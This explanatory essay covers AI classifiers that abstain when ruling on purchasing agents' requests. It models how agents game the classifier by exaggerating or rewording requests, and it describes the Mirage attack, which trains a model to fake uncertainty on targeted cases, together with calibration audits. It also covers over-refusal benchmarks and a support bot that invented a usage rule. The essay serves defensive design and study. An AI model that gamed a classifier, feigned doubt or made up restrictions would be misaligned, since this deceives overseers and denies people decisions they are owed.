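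Credit ratings can be too high when only the buyer sees them. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators measure the risk by the bonds' ratings. Some ratings are private letters sent only to the investor who pays for them. Drexler and Polacek (2026) report in *Market Knows Best* that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. The insurers that faced the largest increases in capital requirements expanded their use of private ratings most. Judging by later defaults, private ratings of investment-grade bonds were about three notches too high, where a notch is one step on the rating scale.

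A Columbia study also found that when a bond moved from the regulator's own rating service to a private rater, its rating rose more than four times as often as it fell, Institutional Investor reports. The rating agency KBRA disputes the scope of the study's conclusions, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. KBRA has a commercial interest in private ratings, but bonds that switch raters are not a random sample, so the comparison can't show that lenient ratings caused all of the difference.

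Auditors and rating agencies are paid by the people they judge, which gives them a reason to judge favorably. A company's own classifier earns no such fees, but the same pressure would appear if several firms sold classification services and an agent's owner could choose among them. The company whose rules apply should therefore choose the classifier, and its ordering system should accept rulings only from that classifier.

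European law addresses the problem by requiring rating agencies to disclose their preliminary ratings. Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2026) explains that the duty covers assessments of both companies and debt. These disclosures reveal when an issuer has collected several preliminary ratings and hired only the most generous agency. The rule makes the rater responsible for disclosure, unlike the IRS, which relies on the applicant to disclose earlier requests. A classifier's operator can easily follow the European approach because it already has the logs.

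### Gaming a classifier that can abstain

Abstention might discourage agents from gaming the classifier, because an agent that exaggerates its case may get no ruling. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study this idea mathematically in *When In Doubt, Abstain*. In their model, the operator first announces when the classifier will permit, forbid or abstain, and each agent then decides how to present its case.

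In their main example, each agent has a true position *x* on a scale from −2 to 2, with agents spread evenly along it. An act is permissible if *x* is above zero. For the purchasing agent, *x* could stand for how separate the needs behind its two orders really are. The agent can present a different position *z*, but misrepresentation has a cost, which grows with the square of the distance. Its payoff is

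[1 if the classifier rules "permitted", otherwise 0] − *γ* × (*z* − *x*)²

where *γ* sets how costly it is to misrepresent the case. Permission is worth 1, so an agent will move at most *K* = 1/√*γ*. The operator loses 1 for every wrong ruling and *c* for every abstention. It chooses a threshold *T*. The classifier permits at *T* or above, forbids at −*T* or below, and abstains in between.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove two main results, which also hold outside this example. First, an operator that abstains optimally never does worse than one that can't abstain. This is true almost by definition, since never abstaining is one of its choices, and it offers no protection against a badly chosen threshold. Second, expecting gaming is no reason for an operator to abstain less. This result assumes that acts the classifier permits are more likely to be permissible than acts it forbids. If so, accepting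 more cases would give unqualified agents easier targets.

The numbers are easiest to follow with *γ* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. Agents can then move at most 1, and the best threshold is also 1:

| True position | Without abstention | With a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| −1 to 0 | Exaggerates to 0 and gets permission wrongly | Doesn't exaggerate and gets an abstention |
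| 0 to 1 | Permitted | Exaggerates to 1 and gets permission rightly |
| 1 to 2 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Operator's loss | ¼ × 1 = 0.25 | ¼ × 0.2 = 0.05 |

With the threshold in place, an unqualified agent would have to move by more than 1, and would lose more by doing so than permission is worth. The operator's loss falls by four fifths. Part of the burden shifts to qualified agents between 0 and 1, which now have to exaggerate to get permission they deserve. On average, exaggerating loses them a third of what permission is worth, and the operator's loss doesn't include this.

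The benefit shrinks as misrepresentation gets cheaper. With *c* still at 0.2:

| *γ* | Farthest an agent will move | Loss without abstention | Loss with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1/9 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Below 1/16 | More than 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a cost of *γ* = 1/9, abstention halves the number of unqualified agents that get permission, but those that still succeed exaggerate so much more that average exaggeration rises. Below 1/16, any agent can reach any position, so no threshold helps. Alkarmi and colleagues consider such low costs rare in practice, but they may be normal for an agent that only has to write another paragraph. The operator can raise the cost by ruling on facts from records the agent can't edit.

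### When a non-ruling is worth having

In the model, an agent gains nothing from an abstention. This assumption fails if the default rule lets the agent act after an abstention. Alkarmi and colleagues do not work out this case. The following calculation is not theirs, but it uses their example, with *γ* = 1 and the threshold still at 1, and makes an abstention worth as much to the agent as a permission.

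An agent can now act if it presents any position above −1. Agents whose true position is above −1 don't need to exaggerate. Those between −2 and −1 have to exaggerate by about 1 at most, and the effort is no greater than the benefit of acting. Practically every agent therefore acts, except one exactly at −2, for which the effort equals the benefit. Half of all agents carry out forbidden acts, compared with a quarter when the classifier never abstained.

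The operator's figures would look good. Three quarters of the requests end in an abstention and the rest in a correct permission, so selective risk is zero. The modeled loss is ¾ × 0.2 = 0.15, below the 0.25 without abstention. If the operator also counted the forbidden acts that follow abstentions, the best threshold in this example would be zero, and the classifier would never abstain.

Sending each non-ruling to a person works much better, though some agents would still game it. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of forbidden acts. Ignoring the wait, a non-ruling is then worth 0.1 to an unqualified agent, which will move up to √0.1, or about 0.32, to get one. About 8% of all agents would exaggerate just enough to turn "forbidden" into a review. In total, about 33% of all agents would bring the reviewer a forbidden act, so about 3% would get approval and carry it out, compared with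 25% without abstention.

The example is very simple, with one feature, one request per agent and a threshold that everyone knows. Real agents can ask repeatedly, which makes gaming even easier. But the calculation is still a good reason for operators to match the default to the act, as the previous section recommends, before they reduce the number of rulings.

### One record for each purchase

The best defence against repeated requests is to count them as one. The operator keeps a single record for each purchase, with every description that any agent submitted, every response and every dropped request. When a new request arrives, ordinary code looks up the record. The classifier shouldn't read the record, because it might copy an earlier approval.

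The code should also handle requests that arrive together. If 20 agents ask about the same purchase within a second, the system has no earlier response on file for any of them. It should accept the first request and hold the others until it has an answer.

Such records have drawbacks even inside one company. They show plans that staff considered and rejected, including some that might embarrass them. People may ask fewer honest questions if they expect managers to read every draft. The operator should limit who can read the records and delete them after a fixed period. An operator that serves competing companies shouldn't pool their records.

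**Matching reworded requests.** An agent can try to escape the record by opening a new purchase request for the same supplies. The operator can compare the supplier, items, project and dates across requests, allowing for small differences, so that changing $6,000 to $5,950 doesn't make the request count as new. Comparing these facts is safer than comparing the wording, which the agent controls.

Suppose an agent has 20 wordings of a request, each with a 5% chance of getting permission. If it can try them all, it gets permission about 64% of the time. If the matching catches 95% of repeats and misses the rest at random, that falls to about 9%. An agent that learns which repeats the matching misses will get permission more often than that.

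False matches are the main problem. If 200 of 10,000 daily requests are repeats, and the system correctly links 190 of them but also wrongly links 1% of the other 9,800, then 98 of its 288 links, about a third, are wrong. Acting on the links automatically would give many honest agents the response to someone else's order. When the purchase numbers differ, a match should lead only to a closer comparison of the facts, and a person should decide any cases that remain unclear.

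The operator should keep the classifier's first response to a purchase until the rule changes or a fact the response depended on changes. A change of fact should appear in the company's records, and the agent shouldn't be able to enter it alone. For example, the agent should get a new ruling if the project manager cuts the second order from $6,000 to $3,000, which brings the total below the $10,000 limit, but not if the agent only gives a new explanation of the original order.

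This rule also preserves the classifier's mistakes, so agents need a way to appeal. Suppose the classifier forbids 1,000 orders a day and is wrong about 90 of them. If every refused agent appeals, reviewers must read 1,000 files to find 90 errors. The operator can reduce the number of appeals by requiring the agent's owner to sign each one and name the fact or clause that the classifier got wrong.

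Each appeal also gives the agent another try. If a forbidden order has a 5% chance of getting through at first and a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of appeals, one appeal raises the chance to about 15%, and a second to 23%. The IRS gives taxpayers a right to only one conference on a ruling request, but offers another if it later proposes an adverse answer on a new issue or on different grounds. A classifier's operator could sensibly adopt the same limit.

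Limiting how often each agent can ask is nearly useless if its owner can start another copy. The operator should link every request to a purchase, a responsible manager and a company, and treat a restarted or replacement agent as the same applicant, much as the IRS rule does with related parties and predecessors. This takes some administration and excludes agents that have no recognised owner. The operator could still let those agents ask general questions, as long as the answers can't be used to release an order.

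None of this stops text written to manipulate the model itself, which calls for general security measures.

An operator can test the whole system by giving a team of test agents 100 forbidden purchases and telling them to reword their requests however they like to get permission. It should run the test first without the record, then with it. If the agents get permission for 40 purchases without the record and six with it, the record has reduced the number by 34. The operator can then examine the remaining six to see whether the matching, the appeals or the classifier's first answer let them through.

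## Keeping the operator from abstaining for its own benefit

Like agents, the operator can gain from a non-ruling, even when a ruling would be better for the company. If the classifier wrongly permits an order, the finance department can find the ruling in the records and ask the operator to explain it. If the classifier declines to rule, a project may stand idle for a week, but its manager will probably blame the reviewers or the supplier.

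### The operator's share of the losses

Chow's rule shows how far this can go. With the losses used earlier (20 for a wrong permission, 4 for a wrong prohibition and 1 for an escalation), the company wants the classifier to escalate when *p*, the probability that an act is permitted, is between 0.25 and 0.95. Suppose the operator answers in full for both kinds of error but bears only a fifth of the loss from escalation, because the reviewers work for the finance department and the delay falls on the project. The range that suits the operator is then

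0.2/4 < *p* < 1 − 0.2/20

or 0.05 to 0.99.

Permitting an order with a *p* of 0.97 has an expected loss of 0.6 for both the company and the operator. Escalating it has a loss of 1 for the company but only 0.2 for the operator, so the operator escalates. If 2,000 orders a day are like this, the company loses an extra 800 a day (2,000 × 0.4), and its reviewers get 2,000 files that should not have been sent to them. The operator can also report a lower selective risk than before.

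This operator faces consequences for wrong prohibitions because refused agents can appeal. If nobody could appeal, it could rule "forbidden" without consequence and so avoid blame without ever declining.

### Officials who avoid complaints

Economists have studied similar behaviour in government agencies, which often learn of their officials' mistakes from complaints. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) points out that an official can avoid complaints by giving people what they ask for, even if they don't qualify. In Prendergast's model, the agency's best response includes ignoring some legitimate complaints and taking too long over decisions.

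Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) describes officials who avoid complaints by doing less. A police officer can avoid a complaint about a wrongful arrest by not making the arrest. When oversight of the IRS increased around 2000, tax investigations fell sharply, reportedly because auditors feared for their jobs.

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) argues that even public-spirited officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. The published version tests this on the commissions that regulate American electricity prices. Where commissioners served longer terms, they reviewed prices more often and households had lower bills. Perhaps commissioners with secure jobs are more willing to start a review that a power company will fight. But the finding is only an association, and places with longer terms may differ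 in other ways.

A classifier's operator can expect the finance department to complain about a wrong "permitted" and an agent's owner to complain about a wrong "forbidden". If the classifier declines to rule, neither has an obvious mistake to complain about.

### Liability for a chatbot's answers

Courts have given companies a further reason to prefer silence. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

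As Pinsent Masons explains, Moffatt had to show that the airline carelessly gave him inaccurate or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. If the chatbot had declined to answer, he would have had no false statement to rely on.

A German court ruled similarly in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely described the clinic's two managing directors, who appear on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as medical specialists. The clinic switched the chatbot off after a warning letter. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German title for a specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word.

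In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court treated this easy repair as evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot. It also found that the clinic should have foreseen the question and prevented false answers before launch. The court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The clinic can appeal.

The filter protects the clinic but does little to help patients. A patient who asks whether the two doctors are specialists needs a plain "no", which is hard to give without using the word "specialist". Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, advises companies to respond to the judgment by filtering topics and escalating to humans. That is sensible legal advice, but companies that follow it will produce more non-rulings.

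Other German courts have reached similar results. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for falsely stating that an association received government funding (OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026)). In a case reported in June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI summaries that linked two publishers to fraud. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*. Google said it would appeal. According to Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?*, the court thought the summaries would be much less useful if people had to verify each one.

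China is more lenient. When a chatbot there gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and that a chatbot's promise doesn't bind its provider. The court found that this provider had taken reasonable care because it used the industry's common accuracy measures and warned users about errors (CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026)). An operator in China can therefore reduce its legal risk by taking care as well as by declining to rule.

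California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Insurance may reduce the pressure on operators. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies, sold through the start-up Armilla, that cover court claims by people harmed by an underperforming AI product. Such cover lowers an operator's losses from a wrong permission, although an insurer might ask for cautious settings in return.

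All these cases concerned false statements to or about people, not advice to an AI agent or harm from a missing answer, so they show only which of an operator's mistakes is more likely to end up in court. A wrong prohibition can also embarrass a company. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. PYMNTS reports that the rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before a co-founder's denial reached users.

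### Measuring over-abstention

The best current figures measure how often models refuse to help, which is only a rough guide to how often they would decline to rule. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter accounts for almost three quarters of the 23.6% total, so the total overstates the model's own caution.

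The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. In a larger pool that included some harmful prompts, a search for typical refusal phrases put the rate at 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. Judging the responses by what they did put it at 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 refuses in a conversational tone that the search misses. Even if the classifier picks its response from a fixed list, the operator should record whether the model, a filter or the surrounding code caused each non-ruling.

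A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology questions, therefore also uses Youden's J, an index of how well a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. A version for abstention would be

*J* = share of unsettled requests declined − share of settled requests declined

Suppose an operator tests classifiers on 100 requests that the finance department has never settled and 100 that it has settled. A classifier that declines 80 of the first group and 10 of the second scores 0.7. One that declines 45 of each has the same overall rate of 45% but scores zero. One that always or never declines also scores zero.

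The company can measure the loss from over-abstention by having the finance director decide a random sample of declined requests, which the classifier also rules on privately. Suppose the classifier's private rulings are right 97% of the time on some kind of purchase, and a wrong permission is a loss of 20. Each escalation is then a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of at most 0.6.

### Pressure to answer too much

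Some operators have the opposite incentive, to abstain too rarely. *RefusalBench* points out that AI companies now compete openly on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. Common tests also reward guessing. Answering can help sales too. The German clinic's chatbot ended each of its false answers by offering an appointment.

Suppose an outside firm runs the classifier. Its contract limits its liability to a quarter of the loss from a wrong permission, and each non-ruling annoys a customer it wants to keep. Its losses and preferred range are very different from those of an operator that mainly fears blame:

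| Whose losses | Wrong permission | Wrong prohibition | Non-ruling | Decline when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.95 |
| An operator that fears blame | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 and 0.99 |
| An outside firm that sells rulings | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.60 |

When *p* is 0.7, the outside firm permits the order. The company's expected loss is then 6, compared with 1 if the order had been reviewed.

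The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a taxpayer a fixed series of questions and then gives an answer, is an example of a tool that answers too readily. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for clear and simple government explanations that leave out the law's complexity. According to Procedurally Taxing, their case study found that the tool gave wrong answers on work clothes, medical expenses and charitable gifts because it oversimplified the rules and asked too few questions.

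*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses one of their examples, in which an employee wants to know whether the cost of a business degree is deductible. The tool asks whether the expense relates to a trade, business or employment that was "already established", a technical legal question that sounds like an everyday one. Its answer seems to allow the deduction, and only afterwards does the tool mention that employees can no longer deduct such costs.

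Cauble also tested a case that the law leaves somewhat uncertain. A man with breathing difficulties leaves a smoky city on his doctor's advice, receives no medical treatment while away, and wonders whether he can deduct the trip as a medical expense. Of the 176 people who read the IRS's published guidance, 77% concluded that he could not, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the tool's questions. Both sources seem to give a definite answer to a question that the courts have not settled. In addition, a user who answers "no" to one of the tool's questions never sees the next, which covers trips for a change of environment.

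A taxpayer who follows the tool's advice gets much less protection than one with a letter ruling. If the advice understated the tax, the taxpayer still owes the full amount and perhaps a penalty, though relying on the tool may count in their favour when the IRS considers the penalty. The IRS declines to issue letter rulings, which bind it, on a long list of questions, but it answers readily through the tool, whose advice doesn't bind it. This difference fits the IRS's incentives well, but the tool also has to serve millions of people with mostly simple questions, so liability may not be the whole explanation.

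Blank and Osofsky (2023) recommend that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled or differs from the automated answer, and that they keep records of the guidance they give. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted 20 of their recommendations, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*.

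### How an operator can fake doubt

An operator can also abstain selectively on purpose. Suppose the firm that runs the classifier has a stake in one pump supplier and wants to hurt a rival. Somebody would appeal if the firm ruled "forbidden" on every order from the rival, so it has the classifier return "unsure" instead. Each order then waits four days for a reviewer, and agents gradually learn to buy elsewhere.

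*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that developers can train a model to abstain for the operator's benefit, an attack called Mirage. In the paper's example, a lender labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a burdensome review, so that regulators see few outright rejections.

Mirage trains the model normally on most cases. On the targeted cases, it trains the model to give the right answer only slightly more probability than the others. With *C* possible answers and a setting *ε* between 0 and 1, the targets are

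right answer: *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*

each wrong answer: (1 − *ε*)/*C*

With two possible rulings and *ε* at 0.1, the model learns to assign 55% probability to the right ruling and 45% to the wrong one. It still favours the right ruling, so an accuracy test shows nothing unusual. But if the classifier needs 95% confidence to permit an order, it will decline every time.

An accurate model with low confidence is badly calibrated, and an auditor can look for that. If the model is right on 95% of the rival's orders but reports 55% confidence, the gap is 40 points. Rabanser and colleagues tested the attack and the audit on several kinds of data:

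| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Overall calibration error before and after | Error at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 points | 58.5 points |
| Estimating age from a face | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points |
| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
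| Predicting income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests, even within the targeted groups. The overall calibration error is a weak check because it averages a large gap in a small group with small gaps elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall error of 1 to 3 points, and with a limit of 3, the loan and income models would both pass. Their audit therefore examines each confidence level separately.

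The first row of the table needs some caution because the training must have disturbed the model's confidence on pictures other than willows. Willows are only 1% of the pictures, so lower confidence on them alone could change the overall error by at most two points, but that error rose by more than 11. A more precise attack would be harder to notice in the overall figure.

An attacker can also choose a higher *ε*, which makes the false doubt milder. In the loan test, raising *ε* to 0.8 reduced the error at the targeted level to 4.2 points, but the targeted applicants' confidence then overlapped much more with everyone else's, so the lender could no longer single them out cleanly. Setting *ε* to zero removed the right answer's small advantage, and accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

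### Auditing a model without seeing inside it

A dishonest operator could show the auditor false scores, or refuse to show its model because the model is a trade secret. *Confidential Guardian* addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The operator first commits to a model, so it cannot swap in another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced the scores on the auditor's reference cases, and that the gap at each confidence level is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed without learning anything about its parameters.

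The auditor has to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy as well as check its calculations. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an operator can always add components to a network that change its confidence scores in a chosen region of inputs and nowhere else. Checking the calculations would not reveal this, because the altered model would still calculate its false scores correctly.

The reference set has to include enough cases from the targeted group. When the researchers removed that group's cases, the audit became much less reliable. A failed audit is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove fraud, because a model can be badly calibrated without anyone intending it.

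The proofs for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, or about an hour for all 9,000 cases. For the network that estimates age from faces, they needed an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per picture. At that rate, a proof for its 4,741 test pictures would take 18 days.

### What would carry over to a language model

The experiments included no language models. The basic idea should carry over, since a developer can train a language model to give chosen probabilities to "permitted" and "forbidden". But a large language model has far more parameters than the face network, so its proofs would probably be far too slow for a routine audit with the methods tested.

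An operator also has easier ways to fake doubt. It could add a line to the classifier's instructions, such as "treat this supplier's delivery terms as ambiguous". Or it could leave the model alone and require 99.9% confidence to rule on the rival's orders but 95% for everyone else's. A calibration audit would not detect the different thresholds because the model's scores would be unaltered. The auditor therefore has to check the instructions and thresholds as well as the model.

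Honest language models also make the audit harder, because their confidence is often badly wrong on difficult questions, as the tests described earlier show. They are usually overconfident, so marked under-confidence on a single supplier would stand out. But the auditor should compare the model's confidence on that supplier's orders with its confidence on similar orders from other suppliers, not with perfect calibration.

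The audit also needs cases with known answers. If the finance department has never decided whether delivery charges count towards the limit, no reference case can show whether the classifier's doubt about them is false. An operator could therefore best hide selective abstention among questions like these.

Within one company, cryptography is usually unnecessary, because an internal auditor can read the instructions and run the model directly. Cryptography is more useful when an outside firm won't reveal its model. Even then, the company would need some assurance that the model that passed the audit also handles its daily requests.

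### Remedies and their side effects

A safe harbour would protect the operator from blame for a wrong ruling if it had followed an agreed procedure, such as checking the facts against records and applying the published thresholds. This can correct the range in which it declines, because the range depends only on the ratios between the losses. If the operator bears a fifth of the loss from every wrong ruling as well as a fifth of the loss from escalation, its preferred range is

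0.2/0.8 < *p* < 1 − 0.2/4

or 0.25 to 0.95, the same as the company's.

The drawback is that the operator also has less reason to improve the classifier, and someone still has to bear the rest of the loss. The safe harbour should limit what the company can claim from the operator, but not what an injured customer can claim from the company. Otherwise someone in Moffatt's position would bear that loss to protect the operator.

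Alternatively, the company could charge the operator for the full loss each time the classifier declines to rule. The operator would still have the same reasons to be accurate, but the company would have to estimate the loss from delay. If it charges too much, the operator will start guessing.

The operator should publish the monthly refusal counts recommended earlier as rates for each topic and requester, to make selective abstention easier to spot. For purchases, it should also break the rates down by supplier. This is worth doing even if nobody suspects fraud. *Bureaucratic Responses* (Prendergast, 2016) argues that agencies often give the worst service to the clients who value it most, and demand the most paperwork from those who already know what they need.

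Small groups will produce false alarms. If the classifier declines 10% of all requests, a supplier with 40 requests will have six or more declined about one time in five by chance. Different suppliers may also raise different questions. A high rate is therefore a reason to look at the files. The company should not set a target for the rate, because the operator could meet it by issuing careless rulings. Detailed rates also show agents where a non-ruling is easiest to get, so the company may prefer to share them only with auditors and the managers who own the rules.

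Deadlines limit how long an escalated request can wait, but a reviewer who is short of time can meet them by refusing every remaining request. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the request should go to a more senior person and the miss should count against the operator. The company should also compare decisions made on the last day with earlier ones to see whether reviewers are rushing.

Appeals should cover non-rulings as well as prohibitions, since an operator whose prohibitions alone can be appealed has a reason to decline to rule instead of prohibiting. But nearly all appeals will come from agents that want permission, so an operator judged by its appeals will learn to permit more, much like the officials in Prendergast's model. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed.

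The most direct check is to hide test cases with known answers among the real requests. To test for bias against a supplier, the company can submit 100 settled orders twice, changing only the supplier's name. If the classifier declines to rule on five orders with the usual supplier's name and 40 with the rival's, the facts of the orders can't explain the difference. This check works for a language model, even without access to its confidence scores.

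Each test case needs a purchase record that the operator can't distinguish from a real one, or the operator could treat it differently. The ordering system has to stop the test order from going out. Matching also has to treat the two versions as separate purchases, because otherwise the second would receive the first one's response. All this takes work, so the company should use the published rates to choose which suppliers and topics to test.

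The known answers should come from the finance department, not from the operator's own summary of the rules. Cauble reports that agency staff often told Blank and Osofsky that their automated tools worked well because the answers matched the agency's own summaries of the law. A test like that can't detect a mistake in the summary. The set should also include requests that the finance department has deliberately left unsettled, where the right response is to decline. Otherwise, an operator could get a perfect score by ruling on everything.
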